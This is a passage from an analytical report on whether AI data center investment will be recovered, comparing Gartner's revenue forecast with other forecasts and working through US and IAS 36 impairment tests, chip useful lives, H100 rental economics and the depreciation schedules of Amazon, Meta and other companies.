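A data center owner sells time on a chip rather than answers, so the effect of falling costs on its revenue also depends on why they fell. If a more efficient model produces ten times as many answers on the same chip, and the price of each answer falls by 90%, the chip earns as much as before. If the saving comes from a new chip, owners of old chips have to match the lower price without the gain in efficiency. Gartner's forecast includes both kinds of saving. Its modeled costs are considerably higher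 for a mix of available chips than for the newest ones, which is bad for owners of the older chips in the mix. Rental prices, which are best considered alongside how long a chip stays useful, show which effect is stronger.

### How other forecasters see it

Bain's September estimate is the closest to Gartner's in method, since it also compares the revenue that infrastructure needs with the revenue likely to arrive. Hart reports that Bain expects existing consumer and enterprise services to bring in $1.8 trillion a year by 2031, against more than $6 trillion needed. The remaining $4.2 trillion would have to come from products companies have yet to develop, such as autonomous machines and advanced drug discovery.

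Bain looks at a single year and Gartner adds up several, but Bain's ratio of about four dollars of AI services for each dollar of yearly infrastructure spending allows a comparison. At that ratio, the nearly $1.9 trillion of spending Gartner gives for 2030 would require about $7.5 trillion of revenue. Gartner's $4.4 trillion would cover almost 60% of that, while Bain's $1.8 trillion covers only 30% of what Bain says is needed.

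Gartner is therefore far more optimistic than Bain about revenue. Much of the gap probably comes from differing definitions. Gartner's May table already shows $1.6 trillion of AI spending outside infrastructure in 2027, so Bain must either be counting a narrower market or expecting almost no growth after that. Bain also leaves the undeveloped products out of its $1.8 trillion, whereas Gartner does not say publicly whether its total includes any.

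The consulting firm McKinsey and the market research firm Dell'Oro estimate spending, which affects how much revenue owners need. They don't estimate revenue, so neither confirms that there will be a shortfall. Hart gives McKinsey's baseline as more than $5 trillion of data center investment for AI through 2030, compared with Gartner's $7.5 trillion. If spending came to $5 trillion and the revenue requirement shrank in proportion, owners would need $5.7 trillion instead of $8.5 trillion. With Gartner's revenue forecast unchanged, the shortfall would fall from $4.9 trillion to $2.1 trillion.

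Dell'Oro, by contrast, projected in August that data center capital spending would exceed $3 trillion "by 2030", with AI chips accounting for about a third. This must be a yearly figure, because Gartner forecasts that AI providers alone will spend nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and more each year after that. Although Dell'Oro's projection covers all data centers, not just those for AI, it suggests that Gartner's figure of nearly $2 trillion for 2030 may be too low. The projection had nearly doubled since January, which suggests that none of these forecasts is very reliable four years out.

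Some lower revenue estimates are already out of date. Hart cites a forecast by ABI Research, another market research firm, that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) will bring in $220 billion in 2030. Anthropic alone is selling at almost a third of that annual rate, with more than three years to go.

### The case for optimism

For the optimistic case to hold, owners only need to pass the easier test from the previous section, which requires $4.5 trillion before tax and running costs. Gartner's whole $4.9 trillion gap does not have to close.

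The table below shows how fast AI revenue would have to grow each year from $1.16 trillion in 2026 to bring owners either that amount or Gartner's $8.5 trillion by the end of 2030. The table is an illustration, not Gartner's work. On Gartner's path, AI revenue grows about 40% a year.

| Share of AI revenue that reaches data centers | Growth needed for $4.5 trillion | Growth needed for $8.5 trillion |
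|---|---|---|
| 30% | 49% | 85% |
| 40% | 34% | 68% |
| 50% | 22% | 56% |

If data centers receive 30% of AI revenue, as Gartner assumes, reaching $8.5 trillion would take AI revenue of nearly $14 trillion in 2030, which is hard to believe. Owners would pass the gentler test if growth were 49% instead of 40%, or if growth stayed at 40% and the data centers' share rose to 40%. Counting running costs would make the test harder to pass, perhaps much harder. Still, neither change is far-fetched, because the one large developer with public accounts passes on about half its revenue and has been growing many times faster than the market.

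The gap is smaller still if Gartner's spending total includes the chips that hyperscalers use in their own products, such as search engines and advertising systems. If a quarter of the spending serves such products and pays for itself there, owners would need about $6.4 trillion from AI customers, and the gap would be $2.8 trillion. The true share could be well above or below a quarter. Even the companies would find it hard to work out, because nobody knows what the advertising would have earned without the new chips. Neoclouds have no such products, so this adjustment doesn't apply to them.

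The most ambitious argument is that AI will improve faster than forecasters assume. Bain's missing $4.2 trillion depends on products that don't exist yet, and more capable AI could make them possible sooner. In early November Anthropic wrote that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", meaning that its models were speeding up the research behind their successors. On November 10 it confirmed in another amendment to its S-1 that it had met the definition. It based this on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. A forecast that extends today's product categories to 2030 could miss most of the revenue from much more capable AI.

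But more capable AI doesn't automatically bring in revenue, and the owners need revenue soon. Businesses have to reorganize their work before they can use more capable AI, and drug companies have to run clinical trials however quickly a model finds a promising molecule. In May, Gartner's John Lovelock said that companies had "limited appetite" for using AI to make disruptive changes and preferred small improvements, although Gartner also expected their spending to take off in 2026. Faster progress would also make each model obsolete sooner, and probably each chip. The optimistic case therefore depends on customers changing their habits within about four years, while the equipment bought in 2026 and 2027 is still earning money.

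## How an impairment is tested and booked: a worked example

An impairment test determines whether a low return leads to a write-down, and the test depends on which accounting rules the company follows. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and other US companies use the US standard, ASC 360-10. Many companies elsewhere use the international equivalent, IAS 36. IAS 36 is considerably stricter, so two owners with identical chips and forecasts can get different results.

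### What triggers a test in the US

US companies do not test their equipment every year. The audit firm EY's *Impairment or disposal of long-lived assets* (2023) explains that a company has to test only when something suggests it may not recover the carrying amount. ASC 360-10 gives these examples of triggering events:

- a large fall in the asset's market price
- a large adverse change in the asset's condition or in how the company uses it
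- a large adverse change in the law or the business climate
- construction costs far above the original budget
- a current loss, combined with past losses or a forecast of further ones
- an expectation that the company will probably dispose of the asset well before the end of its useful life

EY adds a sharp drop in the company's share price and weak demand for a rental project still under construction. *Impairment Testing of Long-Lived Assets to Be Held and Used* (2024), from the accounting firm RSM, adds major order cancellations and changes in technology.

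Any of these could happen to an AI data center, but a low return is not on the list. A cluster of chips that makes a small, steady profit doesn't meet the condition about losses. Falling chip prices are harder to judge, because every chip loses market value as newer ones come out, and its owner allowed for some of that when choosing the useful life. The owner has to decide when the fall is large enough to count.

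### The test itself

After a triggering event, the company identifies the asset group, the smallest set of assets whose cash flows are largely independent of the rest of the business. It then adds up the net cash it expects from the group over its remaining life, including any proceeds from selling it at the end. It leaves out interest payments and does not discount the cash, so a dollar expected in three years counts as much as a dollar today.

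If the total is at least as large as the carrying amount, the company cannot record an impairment, even if the assets would sell for far less than that amount. RSM says this is often misunderstood.

If the total is too small, the company estimates the group's fair value, meaning the price it would get in an orderly sale, and writes the carrying amount down to that. Under US rules, the company cannot reverse the write-down, even if its prospects recover.

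### A $4 billion cluster

Suppose a company pays $4.0 billion for a cluster of AI chips. It expects no resale value and depreciates the cluster evenly over five years, at $0.8 billion a year. In each of the first two years, the cluster brings in $1.04 billion after running costs, which leaves a profit of $0.24 billion after depreciation. If that continued for all five years, the company would earn an average of 12% a year before tax on the average carrying amount of $2.0 billion.

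Then a new chip comes out and rental prices fall. The cluster has three years left and a carrying amount of $2.4 billion.

If the company now expects $0.85 billion a year, the total is $2.55 billion and the cluster passes. There is no write-down, although a buyer who wanted a 12% return would pay only about $2.04 billion:

0.85/1.12 + 0.85/1.12² + 0.85/1.12³ ≈ 2.04

If the company expects only $0.70 billion a year, the total is $2.1 billion and the cluster fails the test. The same buyer would pay $1.68 billion, so the company writes off $0.72 billion. The table compares its accounts with how they would have looked had it kept depreciating as planned.

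| $ billion | Net cash received | Profit without write-down | Profit with write-down | Carrying amount without write-down | Carrying amount with write-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 2 | – | – | -0.72 | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Year 3 | 0.70 | -0.10 | 0.14 | 1.60 | 1.12 |
| Year 4 | 0.70 | -0.10 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Year 5 | 0.70 | -0.10 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.10 | -0.30 | -0.30 | | |

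(Profit is before interest and tax. The first row shows only the write-down.)

The write-down immediately cuts operating profit and shareholders' equity by $0.72 billion before tax. Depreciation then falls from $0.80 billion a year to $0.56 billion, which turns three years of small losses into small profits. As with the $50,000 server, the write-down changes neither the cash received nor the total profit, so by year five equity is the same as it would have been without the write-down. Before then, the lower equity can still cause problems. For example, it could breach a loan agreement that requires the company to keep a minimum level of equity.

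The write-down also makes later returns look better. The $0.14 billion yearly profit is about 17% of the cluster's average carrying amount over those three years. EY notes that written-down assets will probably look very profitable if the forecasts behind the write-down come true. Gartner predicts that owners will not reach a 12% ROIC before the end of 2032, but those who took large write-downs in 2031 could reach it in 2032 without earning any more money.

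Cash the cluster has already earned doesn't count in the impairment test. The cluster brings in $2.08 billion in its first two years and $2.1 billion in the last three, which together exceed its $4.0 billion cost. The company still has to write it down because the future cash is less than the cluster's remaining book value.

Under the US test, a small drop in expected cash can also trigger a large charge. If the cluster is expected to generate $0.80 billion a year, the total equals the carrying amount and there is no charge. At $0.79 billion a year, the cluster fails the test and the charge is $0.50 billion. In an example from EY, a company has an asset on its books at $10 million that would sell for only $6 million. If expected cash is $10.1 million, there is no loss, but if it is $9.9 million, the loss is $4 million.

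### How much freedom the forecast allows

A company close to failing the impairment test has a strong motive to be optimistic, and US rules let it use its own assumptions about what the assets will earn. It can assume rising prices if it has a reasonable basis for doing so. But the assumptions have to fit its internal budgets, and EY reports that staff at the US securities regulator, the SEC, have challenged forecasts that didn't match what companies told analysts. EY also advises companies to be wary of forecasts in which cash flows stay flat for a few years and then rise dramatically.

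That kind of forecast helps a chip owner less than a building owner. A building with 30 years left can pass the impairment test because of growth predicted for the distant future, which nobody can check. The cluster has three years left, so any recovery has to come within that time.

The owner can, however, give weight to an unlikely boom. The rules allow either a single best estimate or a probability-weighted average of several outcomes. Suppose the company sees a 70% chance that the cluster will bring in $2.1 billion over the three years and a 30% chance that a surge in demand will raise this to $3.3 billion. The weighted average is $2.46 billion, so the cluster passes the test. If the company used only the most likely outcome, $2.1 billion, it would have to write off $0.72 billion. EY gives a more extreme case, in which a 30% chance of a windfall lets a company avoid an $85 million charge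 on assets carried at $100 million.

### The same cluster under IAS 36

Under the international standard IAS 36, a company that sees a sign of impairment compares the asset's carrying amount directly with its recoverable amount, with no undiscounted test first. The IFRS Foundation's summary *IAS 36 Impairment of Assets* defines the recoverable amount as the higher of what the company could sell the asset for, less the costs of disposal, and its value in use, which is the discounted value of the cash the company expects from using it.

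The table applies both sets of rules to the cluster after two years. It assumes a 12% discount rate and that no buyer would pay more than the discounted value.

| Expected net cash per year ($ billion) | Three-year total | Value at 12% | US write-down | IAS 36 write-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 2.55 | 2.04 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.80 | 2.40 | 1.92 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.79 | 2.37 | 1.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
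| 0.70 | 2.10 | 1.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Under IAS 36, the write-down grows gradually as the forecast gets worse. Once the cluster also fails the US test, the write-downs under the two standards are about the same size.

This example uses Gartner's 12% hurdle rate for illustration. Under IAS 36, companies use a pre-tax rate that reflects the specific asset's risks. At 8%, the IAS 36 write-down in the $0.85 billion case would be $0.21 billion instead of $0.36 billion, and the US write-down in the $0.70 billion case would be $0.60 billion instead of $0.72 billion.

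IAS 36 also allows a company to reverse the write-down if the asset's prospects improve, but only up to the carrying amount it would have had without the impairment. A year after the company wrote the cluster down to $2.04 billion, depreciation has reduced its carrying amount to $1.36 billion, compared with $1.60 billion on the original schedule. If the company now expects $0.95 billion from it in each of the last two years, the cluster is worth just over $1.60 billion, and the company adds back $0.24 billion.

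### Do low returns lead to write-downs?

Gartner considers write-downs almost certain without a "sustainable ROIC", but the release that Gibson reprinted does not define "sustainable". If it means meeting the 12% hurdle, the claim is wrong under US rules.

Suppose the cluster had brought in $0.85 billion a year from the start. Its profit would be $0.05 billion a year, a return of 2.5% before tax. It would fall short of the 12% return every year but never fail the US test, because the cash still to come would always exceed the carrying amount. For an asset with no resale value, the carrying amount equals the depreciation still to come, so the asset passes the US test if its owner expects at least to break even, before interest, over its remaining life.

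With steady cash flows, a cluster like this one that brings in between $0.80 billion and $1.04 billion a year misses Gartner's hurdle but avoids a write-down. Gartner's claim holds up much better under IAS 36, although the biggest builders report under US rules. Under IAS 36, with a 12% discount rate, the cluster needs $1.00 billion a year after two years to avoid a write-down, close to what a 12% return requires.

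"Sustainable" could also mean a return high enough for the owner to recover its costs. Gartner's argument is stronger on that reading, because its own figures put data center owners close to the US threshold. On the illustrative spending path used earlier, with six-year useful lives, data centers bring in $1.32 trillion in 2030 against $1.09 trillion of depreciation, or $1.21 of revenue per dollar of depreciation. If that ratio stayed the same for the rest of the equipment's life, owners as a group would pass only if running costs were less than about 17 cents per dollar of revenue. Electricity, staff and maintenance could well cost more than that.

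Each owner also tests its own assets separately, so some of the weakest data centers would probably fail even if the average one passed comfortably. Gartner is therefore probably right that its scenario would lead to some write-downs, but they would happen because some owners would lose money, not because most would earn less than 12%.

The write-downs would also be much smaller than the exposure. In the $0.70 billion case, the company writes off 30% of the carrying amount. If owners wrote down all of Gartner's $3.5 trillion by the same 30%, the charge would be about $1.05 trillion. A write-down to zero would require far worse conditions. ASC 360-10 treats a fair value of zero as unusual for an asset still in use, although EY thinks it is less unusual than the rule suggests, since some assets cost more to run than they bring in.

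### How a strong business can cover for a weak cluster

The choice of asset group can matter as much as the forecast. In one of EY's examples, a company has two divisions, each with assets carried at $10 million. It expects $12 million in cash from one and $9 million from the other. Tested together, they would pass, because the expected $21 million exceeds their $20 million carrying amount. But their cash flows are independent, so the company has to test them separately and write down the weaker division by $3 million.

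A cloud company can avoid this result if its clusters depend on one another. The audit firm Deloitte's *2.3 Grouping Long-Lived Assets Classified as Held and Used* says that a company with a fleet of interchangeable trucks, planes or ships may test the whole fleet together if it can't identify each vehicle's cash flows. A cloud company that moves customers' work between clusters is in a similar position, since customers pay for computing power and not for particular chips.

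Suppose the $0.70 billion cluster belongs to a group whose other equipment has a carrying amount of $10 billion and should bring in $15 billion in cash. The group's expected cash is then $17.1 billion against a carrying amount of $12.4 billion, so the group passes the test and the company doesn't book the $0.72 billion write-down. The cluster still loses $0.10 billion a year, but outsiders see only the results of the whole business.

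Chips that bring in no money of their own can be even better protected from a write-down. EY gives the example of a central research facility that a company funds with income from its other activities. The company may test the facility by checking whether the business as a whole can recover the carrying amount of all its assets. Meta could reasonably argue for the same treatment of a cluster it uses only to train its own models, and its advertising income would then count in the test.

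EY does not think four hotels can count as one group just because they share a reservation system, and Deloitte says the same about businesses that share only finance, payroll and IT systems. A common brand and billing system would therefore not be enough to combine a cloud company's clusters. If one AI developer rents a whole cluster under its own contract, that cluster has identifiable cash flows, so its owner, even a hyperscaler, would probably have to test it alone.

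A contract can also require a company to test assets as a group. ASC 360-10 gives the example of a bus company that must run five routes under its contract with a city, one of them at a large loss. The company tests all five together because it cannot drop the unprofitable one. If it were free to drop that route, it would have to test it separately. A cloud company that has promised one customer computing power from five sites, with no right to close any of them, could make the same argument.

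According to Deloitte, companies using the international standard, IAS 36, group assets only by whether their cash inflows are independent, whereas US companies generally look at both inflows and outflows. Large operating costs shared between assets can therefore help justify a bigger group in the US, but not under IAS 36.

### Owners with less cover

A company that owns one data center and rents it to one customer has no other business to include in the asset group tested for impairment, so if rents fall far enough, it has to record a write-down.

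Such companies often borrow heavily, but US rules deliberately exclude debt from the test, so an owner can pass and still run out of money. Suppose the owner of the cluster that brings in $0.85 billion a year owes $2.4 billion at 10% interest and has to repay a third of the loan each year. Over three years it needs $2.4 billion for repayments and $0.48 billion for interest, but the cluster brings in only $2.55 billion. The owner ends up $0.33 billion short even though the cluster is not impaired.

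A borrower may also have to record a larger loss than it ultimately bears. Under some loans, the lender can take the chips but has no claim on the borrower's other property, so the borrower could limit its loss by handing them over. EY explains that the US standard-setter considered an exception for such loans and rejected it, so the borrower has to record the full impairment. If it later hands over the chips to settle the debt, it records the resulting gain separately.

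For an unfinished data center, the company estimates the cash the site will bring in once it is complete and subtracts the cost of finishing it. Suppose a company has spent $1.0 billion and needs another $3.0 billion. If it expects $4.2 billion from the finished site, the remaining $1.2 billion covers the $1.0 billion carrying amount and there is no impairment. If it expects $3.9 billion, only $0.9 billion remains and the site fails the test. A temporary pause does not count as abandonment, so an owner waiting for power or a tenant has some time.

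A decision to abandon an asset removes most of its expected future cash. If the owner of the cluster that generates $0.70 billion a year decides to shut it down after one more year, it can count only that year's cash against the $2.4 billion carrying amount. Discounted at 12%, that cash is worth about $0.63 billion, so the write-down is nearly $1.8 billion instead of $0.72 billion. In a similar example from EY, the owner of a factory with a carrying amount of $15.7 million plans to abandon it within a year and writes it down to $2 million.

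### The same loss under other names

A bad investment in AI chips can cost somebody a lot of money without ever appearing as an impairment of chips.

If a neocloud sells itself cheaply to a larger company, the buyer records the chips at their fair value on the purchase date. The neocloud's shareholders take the loss through the low sale price, and the buyer has nothing to write down. If neoclouds consolidate as Gartner predicts, their shareholders could take a good part of the losses this way.

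A buyer records as goodwill any part of the price that it can't assign to identifiable assets, including any overpayment. Companies test goodwill at least once a year, separately from equipment and after it. Goodwill has no undiscounted cash flow test, so a company may have to write off goodwill from a neocloud purchase even if the neocloud's chips pass that test.

Leases can also change which company records the loss. Under an ordinary operating lease, the owner of the chips keeps them on its books and tests them under ASC 360-10. The company that rents them records its right to use them as an asset and tests that asset under the same rules. Under leases that work more like loans, the owner records the payments it is due instead of the chips, and loses money if the customer stops paying.

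Banks record their losses as bad loans, and investors record theirs as a fall in the value of their shares. These are often the same loss recorded more than once. If a neocloud writes off $0.72 billion on a cluster, and an investor that owns half its shares then marks down its stake by $0.36 billion, the loss on the chips is still $0.72 billion, not $1.08 billion. Anyone who compares the write-downs of 2030 with Gartner's forecast will have to count each loss only once, and also look for losses that never went through an impairment test.

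The least visible alternative is to shorten the cluster's useful life. When assets pass the US test despite a low fair value, RSM recommends that the company consider whether their useful lives are still right. If the owner decides that the cluster has two years left instead of three, yearly depreciation rises from $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion. The extra depreciation lowers profit for two years, with no one-time charge. If the owner retires the cluster immediately and has nothing to sell, it charges the whole $2.4 billion at once, usually as a loss on disposal.

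Shortening an asset's useful life can also cause an impairment, because the test counts only the cash expected in the years the company still plans to use the asset. The cluster brings in $0.85 billion a year, so it passed with three years left and $2.55 billion in expected cash. Cutting its remaining life to two years reduces that cash to $1.7 billion, which is below the $2.4 billion carrying amount, so it fails. Discounted at 12%, the two years of cash are worth about $1.44 billion, so the write-down is $0.96 billion, or 40% of the carrying amount.

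## How long AI chips stay useful: the H100 and the schedules of Amazon and Meta

Gartner says little in public about how long AI chips last. The only clues in the release that Gibson reprinted are the phrase "rapidly depreciating assets" and Will Sommer's prediction that most providers will not recover their investment before "the current generation of AI semiconductors is replaced".

By "replaced," Sommer could mean either that a newer generation of chips goes on sale or that owners take today's chips out of service. Elder, in *Big tech's $680bn buy-now-book-later problem*, puts the gap between new chip architectures from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, at about three years, so under the first meaning providers have about that long to earn their money back. Under the second, they may have five or six years.

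### Three meanings of a chip's life

A chip's physical life ends when it breaks, and its economic life ends when it costs more to run than it earns. Its accounting life is the useful life recorded in the owner's books. Much of the argument about AI chips arises because people use evidence about one of these lifespans to answer a question about another.

Physical failure is probably the owners' smallest concern. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks the posted rental prices of 17 chip models, still includes offers for a group released before 2020. These offers show that some old chips still work, but not how many have failed. Failures reduce a large fleet gradually. If 5% of the working chips failed each year and the owner replaced none of them, about 77% of the original fleet would still work after five years.

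Economic life is harder to determine, because people disagree about which costs to count. Brightman, a critic of the companies' schedules, argues that the real lives of AI chips are much shorter than the five or six years in the accounts (Fortune, 2026). The article defines an asset as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, its depreciation and the cost of the capital tied up in it. This is a good test of whether the purchase was wise, but a poor way to predict when the owner will switch the chip off, because the purchase price has already been spent. An owner who earns $1 an hour from a chip that costs 50 cents an hour to run will keep running it, however much the chip cost to buy.

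Steve Cooper, who writes about accounting for investors, explains in *Hyperscaler depreciation* (2026) that under both US and international rules, an asset's accounting life is the period over which the company itself expects to use it. Two companies can therefore use different lives for the same chip without either being wrong.

### What an H100 costs and what it earns

The H100 is the best test case because it was the standard AI chip of the early boom and has been on the market long enough to have successors. Cloud companies began renting it out in 2023. By late 2025, rental prices had fallen sharply, according to IntuitionLabs. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, cut its price by about 44% in June of that year, and some smaller companies charged as little as $1.49 an hour.

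H100 rents then rose, although most people in the market had expected them to keep falling as Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, arrived. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) introduced a public index of one-year H100 contracts, based on a monthly survey of more than 100 market participants. The index rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. Later readings come from different measures, so the rows below do not form a single series.

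| Date | What the price measures | H100 rent ($ per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contracts | 1.70 |
| March 2026 | One-year contracts | 2.35 |
| October 16, 2026 | Completed rentals at neoclouds | 2.74 |
| October 12–18, 2026 | Median advertised price, no long contract | 3.53 |

The two October 2026 figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The price of completed rentals was 4.6% higher than 30 days earlier, and H100 rents rose again in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

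SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand, especially from AI agents that work through many steps at once. Supply also tightened. Memory prices soared and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, so some operators delayed or dropped new clusters. By March, H100s were nearly impossible to rent for any length of time. Some customers renewed contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier, and some renewals run through 2028. SemiAnalysis sells rental data and helps to arrange rentals, so it benefits from a busy market, but the October transaction prices support its account.

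Older chips did worse. In Sarı's figures, the median posted price for the pre-2020 group fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, while the median for the group that includes the H100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. These medians depend on which companies list which chips each month, and the H100's group also contains cheaper models, but the shortage evidently did not raise the price of every old chip.

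A new H100 without a server cost $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). That is an upper limit on what a used one should sell for, but a poor guide to the actual resale price. Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting academic, warns in the November essay *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026) that the market for used AI chips is thin and that its prices swing with shortages and gluts. An owner selling ten thousand H100s at once would probably get less per chip than one selling ten.

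### When an old chip is no longer worth its electricity

An H100 with its share of the server and cooling uses roughly 1.5 kilowatts. If electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to 12 cents an hour, about 4% of the $2.74 hourly rent. Even if the building, staff and repairs bring the total to 50 cents an hour, the rent is more than five times the running cost, so the owner should keep the chip on.

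A newer chip can change that by doing the same work more cheaply. The B200, a Blackwell chip, rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, about 3.5 times the H100's October rent. The two prices come from different measures, but they suggest customers get very roughly 3.5 times as much work out of a B200. It uses perhaps 1.4 times the power, so it does about 2.5 times as much work per watt.

Suppose B200s were plentiful, and competition pushed their rent down to what it costs to own and run one. The figures here are illustrative:

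- The chip and its share of the server cost $60,000. Over five years of constant use, that is $1.37 an hour.
- A 12% return on the average carrying amount adds 41 cents.
- Running costs add 60 cents.

The total is about $2.40 an hour. Since the B200 does 3.5 times as much work as an H100, nobody would pay more than about 70 cents an hour for an H100. That is still more than the 50 cents it costs to run, so the owner keeps it on. If a later chip did six times the work of an H100 for the same $2.40, the H100's rent could not exceed 40 cents, and the owner should switch it off.

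An owner deciding whether to replace an old chip therefore compares its running costs with the new chip's running costs plus its purchase price. In this example, replacing the H100 is not worthwhile even if the new chip has 2.5 times the performance per watt.

The answer is different when power is scarce. A site limited to one megawatt can run about 670 H100s or about 480 B200s, which draw 2.1 kilowatts each. At the rents above, the H100s bring in about $1,800 an hour and the B200s about $4,500. The new chips would cost about $29 million and raise income by almost $24 million a year, so they would pay for themselves in a little over a year. The owner should therefore scrap the H100s, even though they still earn more than five times what they cost to run, because B200s would earn more from the same electricity.

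But the owner has to be able to get the B200s. When chips are scarcer than power, owners keep their old chips because they can't get replacements. This is closer to what happened in early 2026, when customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September. SemiAnalysis concludes that higher rents lengthen the economic life of existing chips. That holds while chips are scarce, but if chip production catches up while power stays tight, that life could shrink quickly because owners would have reason to replace old chips sooner.

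### Earning back the price

Sommer's claim that providers will not recover their investment in time depends on rents. Suppose an H100 and its share of the server cost $40,000, running costs are 50 cents an hour, and customers rent it all the time. At the October 2025 contract rate of $1.70 an hour, it takes 3.8 years to earn back the price, which is longer than the gap between Nvidia's chip generations. At $2.74, the rate after a year of rising rents, it takes two years, so the claim no longer holds, at least for this chip and before any return to investors.

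An owner who bought that H100 in late 2023 and depreciates it over six years would have $20,000 left on the books at the end of 2026. To recover that in the three remaining years, the chip has to rent for an average of $1.26 an hour. Rents could fall by more than half and the chip would still pass the US impairment test. If the owner planned to use it for only two more years, the required rent would be $1.64 an hour, which the October 2025 rate would barely have covered.

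If the shortage ends and the H100's rent drops to 70 cents, as in the example with plentiful B200s, the chip is still worth running. But it earns only about $1,750 a year after running costs, or a little over $5,000 in three years, which is far too little to pass the test. A buyer who wanted a 12% return would pay about $4,200, so the owner would have to write off almost 80% of the carrying amount while still using the chip.

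This is why heavy use of an old chip is weak evidence about whether it needs a write-down. Its owner can be right to keep using it even if its book value is far too high.

### The companies' schedules

The big companies' annual reports give useful lives for servers and networking equipment, which include AI chips, but do not list the chips separately. The table combines the current lives listed in *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) with the main changes since 2020.

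| Company | Current life of servers | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6 years, but 5 for some equipment | 3 to 4 years in 2020, 4 to 5 in 2022, 5 to 6 in 2024, some back to 5 in 2025 |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | 4 to 5 years, then most to 5.5 in 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally 6 years | 3 to 4 years in 2021, 4 to 6 in 2023 |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | 3 to 4 years in 2020, 4 to 6 in 2022 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | 5 to 6 years in 2023 |

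Nearly every change lengthened the equipment's useful life, partly because of ordinary engineering. Amazon attributed its 2022 change to continuous improvements in its hardware, software and data center designs. The longer lives raised profits substantially. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* quotes company filings showing that the 2022 change cut that year's depreciation by $3.6 billion and the 2024 change cut that year's by $3.2 billion. Elder writes that Alphabet raised its 2023 earnings guidance by $3 billion after lengthening its schedule.

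Amazon then partly reversed course, cutting the estimated useful life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five from January 1, 2025. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute the change to faster development of technology, particularly AI. The change increased depreciation by $1.4 billion in 2025 and reduced net income by $1.0 billion.

Amazon also decided, mostly in late 2024, to retire some equipment early, again citing the pace of AI development. The investment newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet quotes Amazon's statement that this cost about $920 million in the fourth quarter and would cost about $600 million more in 2025. Together, the early retirements and shorter useful lives add about $2.9 billion in charges over five quarters.

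None of that $2.9 billion is an impairment. Amazon recorded about $1.3 billion of asset impairments in 2025, but the fourth-quarter portion was mainly for physical stores. A search of Amazon's accounts for server write-downs would have missed the clearest sign so far that a hyperscaler's equipment was aging faster than planned. Amazon does not say how much of the retired equipment was AI chips, and some of it may have been ordinary servers retired to make room for them.

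On the same day, Meta did the opposite and lengthened the useful life of most of its servers and network assets to 5.5 years. Meta (2025) told investors to expect about $2.9 billion less depreciation that year. The actual reduction was $2.92 billion, which raised net income by $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

Amazon shortened its schedule for some equipment from six years to five, and Meta lengthened its schedule to 5.5, so the two ended up close together. Amazon's schedule for the rest of its servers is still longer than Meta's. The companies also have reasons to differ, because Amazon rents its chips to customers, who can ask for newer ones. Meta doesn't rent computing power to outsiders and can move an old chip from training models to choosing advertisements for as long as that is profitable. Still, the two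 companies moved in opposite directions while looking at much the same technology, which shows how much judgment is involved.

In 2026, Meta extended the useful life of some non-AI servers to seven years, according to the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist. This suggests Meta sees a growing difference between ordinary servers and AI equipment, which is hidden when most servers are assigned a single useful life. Microsoft also lengthened the lives of its data centers, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (July 30, 2026). Sean found no change to server lives in Microsoft's annual report for the year that ended in June, so the extension may apply to buildings, or only to later years.

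So far, Amazon has absorbed the growth in depreciation without much trouble. Depreciation and amortization rose from 11% of AWS's sales in the first quarter of 2024 to 19% two years later, yet the operating margin barely changed, at just under 38%, according to Hudson Labs. Calcalist cites a projection that yearly depreciation at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta could exceed $430 billion within five years. If all of it came from equipment with a six-year life, cutting that life to five years would eventually increase depreciation by as much as $86 billion a year. The real effect would be smaller, because the total includes buildings.

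### What a longer life does to profit

Suppose a company buys $1 billion of AI servers. After three years, their earning power falls so far that they fail the impairment test, and the company writes them down to their fair value of $200 million.

| Useful life | Depreciation per year ($ million) | Left after three years ($ million) | Write-down ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 250 | 250 | 50 |
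| 5 years | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| 6 years | 167 | 500 | 300 |

With a six-year life, yearly profit is $83 million higher than with a four-year life, or $250 million higher over the three years. The write-down is also $250 million larger, so the servers have cost the company $800 million in either case.

The benefit can last much longer for a company that keeps buying servers. If it buys $1 billion of them every year, annual depreciation rises to $1 billion after four years on a four-year schedule, or six years on a six-year schedule, and stays there. After that, the longer schedule no longer raises profit, although it still leaves the servers with a higher book value. If purchases grow every year, the longer schedule keeps raising profit, because the newest servers are always the largest part of the fleet. The companies' purchases have grown throughout the AI boom, so a schedule that is too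 long could keep overstating their profits until spending slows.

### Burry's charge

Michael Burry, the investor whose bet against the US housing market became the subject of *The Big Short*, made the best-known attack on these schedules in November 2025. In a post on X, he called extending useful lives "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that the big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025). By 2028 this would overstate profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta, according to The Deep Dive's *Michael Burry Flags Big Tech's Depreciation Tweaks Could Overstate Earnings*.

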